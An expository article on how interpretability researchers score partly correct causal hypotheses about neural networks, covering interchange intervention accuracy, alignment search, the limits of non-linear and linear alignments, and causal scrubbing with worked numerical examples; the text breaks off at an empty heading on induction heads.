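# Metrics for partly correct causal hypotheses about neural network computation

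## What it means for a hypothesis about a network to be partly right

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research aimed at working out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Each unit in the network holds a number, called its activation, and computes it from earlier activations by a rule that anyone with a copy of the network can look up. But a person can't understand the network by reading a billion such rules, so researchers want a shorter account. A causal hypothesis is a short account that is precise enough to test. It specifies which quantities the network computes, where it holds them and how they produce the output.

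Causal hypotheses about trained networks are almost never exactly right, so researchers score how close they come. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matched manipulations after which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output. The fraction of loss recovered under causal scrubbing measures how much of the network's performance remains when researchers make every activation replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. Approximate causal abstraction measures the distance between the network and the algorithm after matching manipulations. These scores can rank the same hypotheses differently, largely because "partly right" covers several different situations.

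### Two causal models and a map between them

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms, which are rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a mechanism by setting a variable directly and then recomputing everything downstream of it.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with a referendum. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. A detailed model has one variable for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total. Running an advertisement that the campaign had left out is an intervention, and the votes and the total change accordingly. A coarser model replaces the 99 votes with totals for three groups, each made up of people who respond to the advertisements in the same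 way, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won. Only some interventions make sense in both models. Running an advertisement does, but forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarser model, which has no variables for individual votes.

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the activations, its mechanisms are the computations that the weights define, and an intervention overwrites an activation during a run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that networks are easier to study in this respect than the weather or an economy, because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable perfectly. The hypothesised algorithm is a second causal model with far fewer variables. The network is called the low-level model and the algorithm the high-level model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026)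 is a recent example of work that treats both as causal models. The high-level model can be a hand-written program, but *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also counts pruned networks and circuits (small sub-networks thought to carry out the computation) as candidates.

An alignment maps each variable of the high-level model to a group of activations in the network, with a rule for computing the variable's value from them. It leaves out activations that belong to no group. A causal hypothesis consists of both the high-level model and the alignment, so an error in either can cause a bad score.

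### One interchange intervention, step by step

The standard teaching example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use triangles, squares and pentagons as the objects. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for "the left pair is equal" and one for "the right pair is equal", and outputs True when they have the same value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Four units of its first hidden layer align with the left-pair variable and the other four with the right-pair variable.

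We can test the hypothesis with the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Each input has only one equal pair, the left in the base and the right in the source, so the answer for both is False. We then run the high-level model on the base input but set the right-pair variable to True, its value on the source input. Both intermediate variables are now True, so the expected output is True.

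The matching operation in the network is an interchange intervention: we run the network on the base input while overwriting the four right-pair units with their activations on the source input. The hand-built network passes this test by outputting True. Since it outputs False on each input alone, it must have combined the left half of the base computation with the right half of the source computation, as the algorithm does.

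A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still fail such a test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units, with activations (rounded) h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and answers true when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. That happens only for the input (1, 1), so the network is correct on every input. One test of the hypothesis that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second is to run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value on the source input (1, 1). In the high-level model, both inputs are now true, so the output is true. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers false.

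The error in this case was in the alignment. The hidden units represent the two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues rotated the axes back and made the swaps along the new ones, the network's output matched the high-level model's every time.

### Replacements that should change nothing

In an interchange intervention, the hypothesis often predicts a particular change in the output. Other tests use only predictions of no change. If a hypothesis implies that some part of the network carries no information relevant to the task, then replacing that part's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random from the data, should not hurt the network's performance. This replacement is called a resampling ablation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a systematic way to test hypotheses using only resampling ablations.

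The same reasoning applies to parts that do matter. In Redwood Research's example, one part supposedly registers only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so a researcher can replace that part's activation on one input with its activation on the other, and the network's behaviour should stay the same. Likewise, in the equality task, if the right pair is unequal, the right-pair units can take their activations from any other input with an unequal right pair, whatever the shapes. If the output changes, those units were carrying information that the hypothesis leaves out.

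Earlier researchers set the activation to zero or to its average over the data. Redwood Research objects that this tests a different claim. A network may need a part's activations to stay in their usual range even when their variation across inputs carries no information about the task. Zeroing the part can then severely harm performance even though the hypothesis is correct. Substituting an activation from another real input keeps the usual range and removes only the connection with the current input.

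### Exact abstraction, and why it is not enough

A high-level model is an exact causal abstraction of a network if two procedures give the same values for every intervention that the alignment can translate. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run, and use the alignment to translate the resulting activations into values in the high-level model. In the second, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern describe the requirement in terms of the same two procedures, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states it as a condition that intervening and abstracting must commute. In symbols, τ(L after i) = H after ω(i) for every such intervention i, where L is the network, H is the high-level model, τ translates values and ω translates interventions.

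The hypothesis holds only if the network passes every test, so a single failure would refute it. The equality task with three shapes has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source when one variable is swapped, and 531,441 when both variables take their values from separate sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked by computer that their hand-built network passes on all of them.

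This exact standard is of little use for trained networks. Training rewards good outputs, whether or not the network matches a particular algorithm, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues remark that the exact relation "rarely obtains in practice". They did find alignments with complete agreement in two cases where the task was narrow and the network had mastered it, but they do not expect this for complex empirical tasks. The definition also does not distinguish between degrees of error, so it rejects a hypothesis that fails on one swap in half a million just as it rejects one that somebody made up. For this reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction*, call the exact notions "all-or-nothing" and prefer a graded one.

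The hypotheses that pass most easily are also the least informative. A high-level model with no intermediate variables makes no claim about the inside of the network, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it is trivially faithful. At the other extreme, any circuit is a perfect abstraction of itself. Adding detail to a hypothesis creates more ways for it to be wrong. Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small network judges whether brackets balance. Two pairs of these claims recovered 88 and 84 per cent of the network's performance, and all three together recovered 72 per cent. If only exact faithfulness counted, the hypothesis with no intermediate variables would rank above all of these.

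### Four ways of being partly right

A hypothesis may be right on most inputs and wrong on the rest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) measured this kind of partial success. It took 1,000 examples from a language-inference dataset, linked two of them whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, and looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. Within that set the abstraction holds exactly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also divides the inputs into a well-interpreted and an under-interpreted region, then uses the contrast to find distinctions that the hypothesis lacks. A hypothesis can also fail on a minority of inputs because it confuses two correlated features. If a unit detects feature A, but the hypothesis says it detects a feature B that nearly always occurs with A, the mistake shows only on the few inputs where one feature is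 present without the other. Redwood Research calls this a common way to be partially correct, and how much it matters depends on whether anyone cares about those inputs.

A hypothesis can also be partly right by being close on all inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare a model that adds whole numbers with one that handles only multiples of ten. Rounding both addends down to a multiple of ten and then adding them gives either the true sum, rounded down in the same way, or ten less. It gives ten less when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. A metric that counts only exact matches gives this model 55 per cent, while one that measures the largest error gives ten, which is small if the sums run into the millions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* bases its graded notion on this kind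 of closeness, requiring the outputs of the circuit and the interpretation to lie within a set distance of each other.

A hypothesis can also be right about only some of its variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the equality task and tested several high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly. One had a single intermediate variable for whether the left pair is equal. In the first layer of the network, swapping that variable gave the expected output between 85 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the layer and how much of it they swapped. Another model had a variable for the identity of the first object. Swapping that variable gave the expected output between 49 and 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance for a task with two answers. If a hypothesis contained both variables, it would be nearly right about the first but no better than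 chance on the second, and an average over swaps of both would not show which variable it had right.

Even a perfect score for a variable can leave open whether the network stores that variable or only the information that determines it. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found activations that acted, on every swap, as a record of whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"). A further search split the same activations almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second. The network was storing the two words there, and the entailment was present only as something that could be worked out from them.

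Finally, a hypothesis may be right only about average performance. Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong. After all the replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, it still gets 10 wrong, but a different 10. The hypothesis correctly predicts accuracy but is wrong about the network's behavior on 20 inputs, namely the 10 it used to get wrong and the 10 it gets wrong now.

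These situations can overlap, as the sums in tens do, and none is best in general. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the use, and that safety may require a perfect account of some kinds of input while others matter less. A hypothesis that is right about the average may be enough to explain why a network does well on a benchmark, but it is nearly useless for predicting what the network will do on a rare and dangerous input. A hypothesis that is right on most inputs helps with that prediction only if the dangerous input is among them.

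A single percentage does not show which of these situations produced it. The left-pair hypothesis scored 85 per cent in the smaller of the trained networks when the swaps changed a single direction in the first layer. Redwood Research's hypotheses recovered 84 per cent on the bracket task and 86 per cent on another, in which a small language model continues repeated sequences of text. These figures are similar, but the first comes from counting swaps and the other two from comparing average losses. In a comment some months after publication, one of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret its numbers, and could not tell whether the explanations they had tested were basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions.

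## Interchange intervention accuracy

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) introduced interchange intervention accuracy to measure how far a hypothesis succeeds when some swaps fail.

### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the score as an average over interventions i, drawn from an intervention distribution P:

IIA = E[ 1{ output of τ(L after i) = output of H after ω(i) } ]

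As before, L is the network, H is the high-level model, τ translates activations into values of H, and ω translates interventions. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average. IIA is therefore the probability that the two outputs agree after a swap drawn from P. It is a special case of the general formula for approximate causal abstraction.

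Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is less strict than exact abstraction because it compares only the outputs and averages over the swaps. With n inputs, there are n² pairs of base and source for each variable, so researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of pairs.

If P only draws swaps in which the base and the source are the same input, each swap replaces activations with the values they already have. The network and the high-level model therefore both give their ordinary answers, and IIA is the share of inputs on which they agree. If the high-level model solves the task, this share is the network's task accuracy. These swaps don't test the network's internal computation, and each one in a sample pulls the score towards the network's accuracy.

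### A correct network that scores 81.25 per cent

*Inducing Causal Structure* includes a network small enough to check by hand. Like the tilted network in the previous section, it computes "x₁ and x₂" with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.50 for (1, 0), 0.55 for (0, 1) and 1.05 for (1, 1), so the network is correct on all four inputs.

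The hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. Four bases, four sources and two units make 32 possible swaps. The network disagrees with the high-level model on six of them, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. In all six, the high-level model outputs True and the network answers False:

| Unit replaced | Base | Source | h₁ + h₂ after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
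| h₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| h₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 |
| h₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |

The failures come from the two small weights of 0.05, which let each unit receive a little of the other unit's input. The two large weights add up to 0.95, so the total exceeds the threshold of 1 only when both small weights contribute. That requires each unit's value to come from a run in which both inputs were true. After the swaps in the table, at least one unit's value comes from a run in which the other unit's input was false.

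An accuracy of 81.25 per cent makes the hypothesis look better than it is. The high-level model outputs True after eight of the 32 swaps, and the network matches it in only two of these. In both, the base and the source are (1, 1), so the swap changes nothing. In the other six, which combine two different runs, the network outputs False. A network that always output False would score 75 per cent.

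### How the score treats partial agreement

IIA depends only on the network's top answer. Four of the six failures are exact ties at the threshold, which count as False in the 81.25 per cent score. If ties counted as True, the same network would score 30/32, or 93.75 per cent.

*Inducing Causal Structure* then repairs the network with one step of interchange intervention training, which uses a swap as a training example and the high-level model's answer as the target. After the step, the two large weights contribute about 1.08 against a threshold of about 0.95, and all 32 swaps pass. The small weights are still 0.05, so each unit still picks up some of the other's input, but this no longer causes the six failures seen before the repair. Similarly, a swap in a language model could cut the probability of the right answer from 99 to 51 per cent without affecting IIA.

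Interchange intervention accuracy gives every wrong answer the same score of zero. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, gives an example from two-digit addition. The base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the swapped variable records whether to carry a one. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't, so after the swap the high-level model outputs 32 instead of 42. A network that answers 33 gets the same zero as one that answers 900. A network that still answers 42 also gets zero, although this is a different kind of failure because the swap had no effect.

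IIA is too coarse for some hypotheses. In the benchmark's indirect object identification task, a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The hypothesis for this task predicts how strongly the model prefers one name to the other, so Mueller and colleagues measure the squared error in the predicted preference instead of IIA.

Since an average can hide a variable that fails, as the equality task showed, researchers should report a score for each variable. But that isn't always enough. In the Boolean network, both variables score 13 out of 16, so the breakdown by variable reveals nothing. Sorting the swaps by kind reveals the problem at once:

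| Kind of swap | Swaps | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Base and source identical | 8 | 8 |
| Base and source different, False expected | 18 | 18 |
| Base and source different, True expected | 6 | 0 |

Accuracy is also more informative when reported separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. The benchmark's task on facts about cities has equal numbers of both. Each prompt asks for a city's country, continent or language, and the swap targets either that fact or a different one. Replacing the entire activation vector changes all the facts together, so it tends to succeed on swaps that should change the answer and fail on the others. Averaged over layers, it scores between 45 and 53 per cent, but an alignment that works half the time on both kinds could get the same total.

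Finally, Mueller and colleagues exclude every example in which the language model answers the base or the source incorrectly, which keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from lowering the score. The score therefore covers only inputs the model answers correctly, and a hypothesis can score well without explaining any of the model's errors.

### Searching for the alignment

With two hidden units, a researcher can try alignments by hand. A layer of a language model has thousands of activations, and nobody knows in advance which directions among them hold a given variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on finding alignments, learns the directions from examples. It works as follows:

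1. Choose a layer, a variable and the number k of coordinates that should hold the variable. Start with a random rotation R, which expresses the layer's activation vector h in new coordinates as Rh.
2. Draw a base and a source, and make the swap in the high-level model to get the target answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and rotate both activation vectors. Copy the first k coordinates of the source's vector into the base's vector, rotate back with R⁻¹, and let the network finish its run.
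4. Adjust R to make the target answer more probable, leave the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat from step 2 with new inputs.

Step 4 uses the probability of the target answer because IIA is either 0 or 1 on each swap, which doesn't show which way to turn R. The search minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A lower cross-entropy usually means a higher IIA.

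The method therefore chooses the alignment using nearly the same quantity that researchers later use to evaluate it. In Llama-3.1 8B, one of the language models in the benchmark, an activation vector has 4,096 entries, so the search adjusts thousands of numbers even to find a single direction. The benchmark's multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples. A high score on the training pairs may show only that the search has fitted those pairs, so researchers need to measure IIA on inputs the search didn't use.

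Even if accuracy is high on held-out inputs, the alignment may do part of the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Detecting this takes controls, such as running the same search on a network with random weights, or for a variable that the network's task doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that earlier searches sometimes scored above chance even on random networks.

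### Scores for language models

The benchmark provides IIA values for several variables, language models and search methods. The table gives IIA percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Selected activations" means the search chose which individual activations to swap, without rotating them. The last column gives the better result from two non-linear variants of DAS from a later competition.

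| Variable | Whole vector | Selected activations | DAS | Non-linear variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) | 95 (100) |
| Position of that answer in the list | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
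| Carry in two-digit addition | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

The highest scores are the least informative because they are for the first variable, which is the model's answer itself. Once the network has computed the answer, copying the whole vector copies the answer too, which requires no search and no knowledge of how the model found it. The search makes more difference for the position of the answer, which is an intermediate step. DAS averages 77 per cent there, compared with 46 per cent for copying the whole vector.

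Results are worst for the carry variable. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B, DAS averages 31 per cent, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level, and on Llama-3.1 they see only faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may add without a carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

DAS has the best results overall, but it is the only method in the comparison that fits its directions to the high-level model. Mueller and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features without reference to any hypothesis. Swapping selected features worked no better than swapping individual activations. Part of DAS's lead may therefore come from its greater freedom to fit the hypothesis, and IIA alone doesn't show how large that part is.

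The same doubt applies to the last column. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team entered the part on locating variables and added non-linear steps to DAS, which raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues call this gain significant, but they warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

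### Alignments without restrictions

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires an alignment to be a rotation. Any reversible function would do, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues examined what happens when researchers allow all of them. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, and passes every interchange intervention, under these assumptions:

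- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated function can compute from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. And since each output has some setting of the activations that produces it, the function can turn the result of a swap into activations that produce the required output. The alignment then computes the answer, and the network only has to read it out.

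The theorem shows that such alignments exist but doesn't show that a search can find them, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a small network on the equality task from the previous section. When the alignment was a rotation, IIA for the two equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally be taken to show where the network holds them. When the alignment was a reversible neural network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. On networks with random weights, the most complex alignments scored over 80 per cent.

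A further experiment used indirect object identification and the Pythia language models, with a hypothesis that has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear alignments reached 100 per cent IIA on models with random weights, and also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. Both results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model has 410 million parameters and starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment scored nearly 100 per cent on it at every stage of training. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

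These scores came from held-out sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues put different names in the training and test sets, IIA on the test set was low. The alignment had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order from the model, and testing on new sentences exposed this only when the names were also new.

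Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the result a dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. Researchers had earlier debated the same question, without settling it, about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network.

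### Replies to the theorem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. It compares the result to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle's older argument that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, the claim that a system carries out a computation becomes trivial. On this view, the network does implement an algorithm that passes every swap under a contorted alignment, since the alignment gives full control over the network's answers. But an implementation in this minimal sense need not explain anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on untried inputs.

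The paper illustrates this with a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the two results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. If it doesn't, the original test didn't show that the child uses this method. The paper also cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear alignments helped predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. For example, one task is to judge whether a price lies between two bounds, and an altered version gives the price in Turkish lira.

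This reply fits the experiment in which a nearly perfect score did not carry over to unseen names. The suggestion that contorted alignments are too hard to learn in practice is less convincing, because it fits only one of the hypotheses that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested on the equality task. That hypothesis had a variable for the identity of the first object, and its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of alignment. For the equality variables, the same kind of reversible network learned nearly perfect alignments.

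### Linear alignments can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear alignments is not a sufficient precaution. For example, we could take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and add one unit that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine). The unit would have no outgoing connections, so it couldn't affect anything the model does.

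A swap along a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural can support a false hypothesis. If the base has a masculine subject and the source a feminine one, both singular, they differ by 2 on the gender unit and not at all in number. The swap nevertheless moves the base by 1 on the gender unit and by 1 towards the plural. If this changes the verb, the result supports the hypothesis that a feminine subject calls for a plural verb, although the model doesn't use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

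With a rotation, the shift towards the plural can't exceed half the gap in gender. A general linear map, whose axes don't have to stay at right angles, can make the shift as large as necessary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear alignment always exists if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

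The effect also appeared in ordinary language models without any added units. The alignments were rotations plus a general linear map on two of the coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, these alignments made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1 8B, they made the carry variable respond to swaps, which rotations alone had failed to do. Judged by IIA alone, the Llama result would look like progress on the hardest variable in the benchmark.

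Two checks suggest that the plane found by the alignment is not a real carry variable, even though the swaps succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues first moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded how the model's answer changed. In a real carry variable, the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one should also be the direction that changes the answer, but the two directions were at right angles. The researchers then removed the plane from the model's activations, and accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the plane, which the successful swaps did not reveal. It might still use the plane when it is present, because a second copy of the carry elsewhere could make up for the removal.

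## Fraction of loss recovered under causal scrubbing

Removing the plane from Llama's activations showed how well the model could add without it. Causal scrubbing extends this kind of check to everything a hypothesis treats as replaceable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate causal claims about circuits.

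### The algorithm on a small example

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), the full write-up of Redwood Research's method, explains the algorithm with a network that receives three numbers. The correct answer is True if the first or the second number is greater than 3. The high-level model has three nodes: A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. The network has a part for each node, plus a fourth part, C, that also feeds into D. Under the hypothesis, C is irrelevant.

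Causal scrubbing first copies the network into a tree, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. In the original network, A, B and C all read the same three numbers, so changing the first number for B would also change it for A. In the tree, we can change the first number for B, where it should make no difference, without changing it for A, where it matters.

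Now take the input (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is True. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D should be True on this input. Pick another input at random on which D should also be True, such as (1, 9, 2), and let it stand in for the original.
2. On (1, 9, 2), A should be False and B should be True. For A, pick a random input whose first number is 3 or less, such as (2, 5, 8). For B, pick one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (7, 4, 0). For C, pick any input at all, such as (6, 1, 3).
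3. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 2 and take the other two numbers from a random input, such as (9, 0, 1). A now receives (2, 0, 1). In the same way, B keeps its 4, takes the rest from (3, 8, 6) and receives (3, 4, 6).
4. Run the network with these inputs to A, B and C, and compute the loss of D's answer against the correct answer for the original input.
5. Repeat the procedure for many original inputs. The average is the scrubbed loss.

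By step 4, nothing from (5, 6, 7) reaches the network. A should even be False, though it was True on the original input. But if the hypothesis is right, D still outputs True.

When several inputs to the same node are irrelevant, as in step 3, the algorithm takes all their values from one random dataset example. Chan and colleagues considered using a separate random example for each, but then the result would depend on how finely a researcher had divided the network into parts.

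The tree allows combinations that ordinary interventions can't produce. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions*, give a four-node network whose output can depend on at most two different inputs when researchers overwrite its activations directly, but on three in the tree version. However, the number of paths, and therefore the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

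### What the algorithm takes from the hypothesis

Causal scrubbing intervenes only in the network, whereas the test behind IIA makes each swap in both the network and the high-level model. Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model to determine which inputs can replace each other, so the hypothesis only has to sort inputs by whether they are greater than 3, without specifying which activations mean "greater than 3". Chan and colleagues consider this enough for a meaningful test, though not enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

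Sorting inputs in this way can commit a researcher to more than they intended. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit is active when a certain concept is present. Scrubbing will then replace a weak activation with a strong one, as long as the concept is present in both inputs, so the hypothesis also implies that the strength doesn't matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a direct test of this claim, in which the researchers forced activations to one of two values and measured the task loss.

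At the other extreme, a hypothesis can propose a high-level model that passes the complete input from node to node until the end. Two inputs then count as equivalent only if they are identical, so scrubbing has nothing to replace. Jenner and colleagues point out that the method always accepts this hypothesis, although it explains nothing. A scrubbed loss is therefore informative only if we also know how many replacements the hypothesis allowed.

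### Maximum entropy

The researcher chooses the swaps when measuring interchange intervention accuracy, whereas in causal scrubbing the hypothesis and the data determine how to draw them. Chan and colleagues prove that, under scrubbing, every node receives each combination of hypothesised values exactly as often as it would on ordinary data. They also prove that, of all the ways to draw inputs that meet this condition, scrubbing uses the one with the maximum entropy, meaning the most unpredictable one.

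For example, suppose that the numbers in the earlier task run from 0 to 7, all equally common, and that the first two numbers always happen to be equal in the data. There are then eight possible pairs, from (0, 0) to (7, 7). A and B always agree, because both numbers are greater than 3 or neither is. Scrubbing preserves this agreement but otherwise draws A's first number and B's second number independently, so A might get a 4 while B gets a 7. This gives 16 pairs with both numbers above 3 and 16 with neither, for a total of 32. Drawing the two numbers with no restriction would give 64 pairs, but A and B would disagree in half of them, which never happens in the data.

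Scrubbing keeps only the correlations that the network uses according to the hypothesis. If the network actually relied on the two numbers being equal and the hypothesis left this out, scrubbing destroys that correlation, and the loss will probably rise.

The proof goes backwards through the tree, one node at a time. Let y be a node's output, x its inputs, and z the other values that the algorithm has drawn so far. Since x determines y,

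entropy(x, z) = entropy(x) − entropy(y) + entropy(y, z) − I(x; z | y)

where I(x; z | y) is the information that x and z share once y is known. The first fact fixes entropy(x) and entropy(y), and the previous step of the proof has already shown that entropy(y, z) is as large as it can be. The last term can't be negative. Scrubbing makes it zero, because it chooses x by looking only at y. The total is therefore as large as the condition allows.

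### From a loss to a percentage

The scrubbed loss means little until we compare it with the network's own loss and with the loss of a network that has lost the ability in question. The usual score is:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − network's own loss)

If the baseline loss is 1.0, the network's own loss is 0.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. Redwood Research normally calculates the baseline by shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that the network's answers are unrelated to the answers they are scored against.

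The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. If the replacements happen to reduce the scrubbed loss to 0.1, the score is 112.5 per cent. If they increase it to 1.2, the score is −25 per cent. Redwood Research warns about both possibilities and calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction". It treats the score as an arithmetic aid for comparing average losses, with values closer to 100 per cent indicating that the hypothesis's predictions fit the network better. A true hypothesis predicts no change in the loss, so a score of 120 per cent is as far from the prediction as a score of 80 per cent.

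### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

A useful score should get worse as the hypothesis does. To check this, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes an experiment with a small hand-built program that receives four random digits and adds the first two, then the third, then the fourth.

The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program could add the digits. All 24 give the right total and differ only in their intermediate steps. The researchers ran causal scrubbing with 10,000 resamples and measured the mean squared error. The true hypothesis had a loss of 0. Exchanging the first two digits did not increase the loss, since their sum is the same either way. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2, close to the theoretical value. A random digit has a variance of 8.25, and the difference between two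 unrelated totals involves eight digits, so the expected loss is 8 × 8.25 = 66.

The remaining hypotheses had higher losses than the true one, and the loss rose with the number of computations they got wrong. If a hypothesis puts a digit in the wrong place, scrubbing replaces the digit that the program adds there with a random one. The total loses a correct digit and gains an unrelated one, which adds 2 × 8.25 = 16.5 to the expected squared error. The table gives the expected losses calculated this way, counting the first two positions as a single place and using 66 as the baseline.

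| Digits in the wrong place | Number of hypotheses | Expected loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 33 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 49.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 66 | 0% |

The four worst hypotheses should score no better than shuffled labels, even though each describes a procedure that always gets the right answer. The score therefore depends on the intermediate steps as well as the final total.

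In this example, the percentage is the share of digits that the hypothesis puts in the right place, because every mistake adds an independent error of the same size and the squared errors add up. There is no reason to expect this in a trained network, where some mistakes matter far more than others.

### Induction heads

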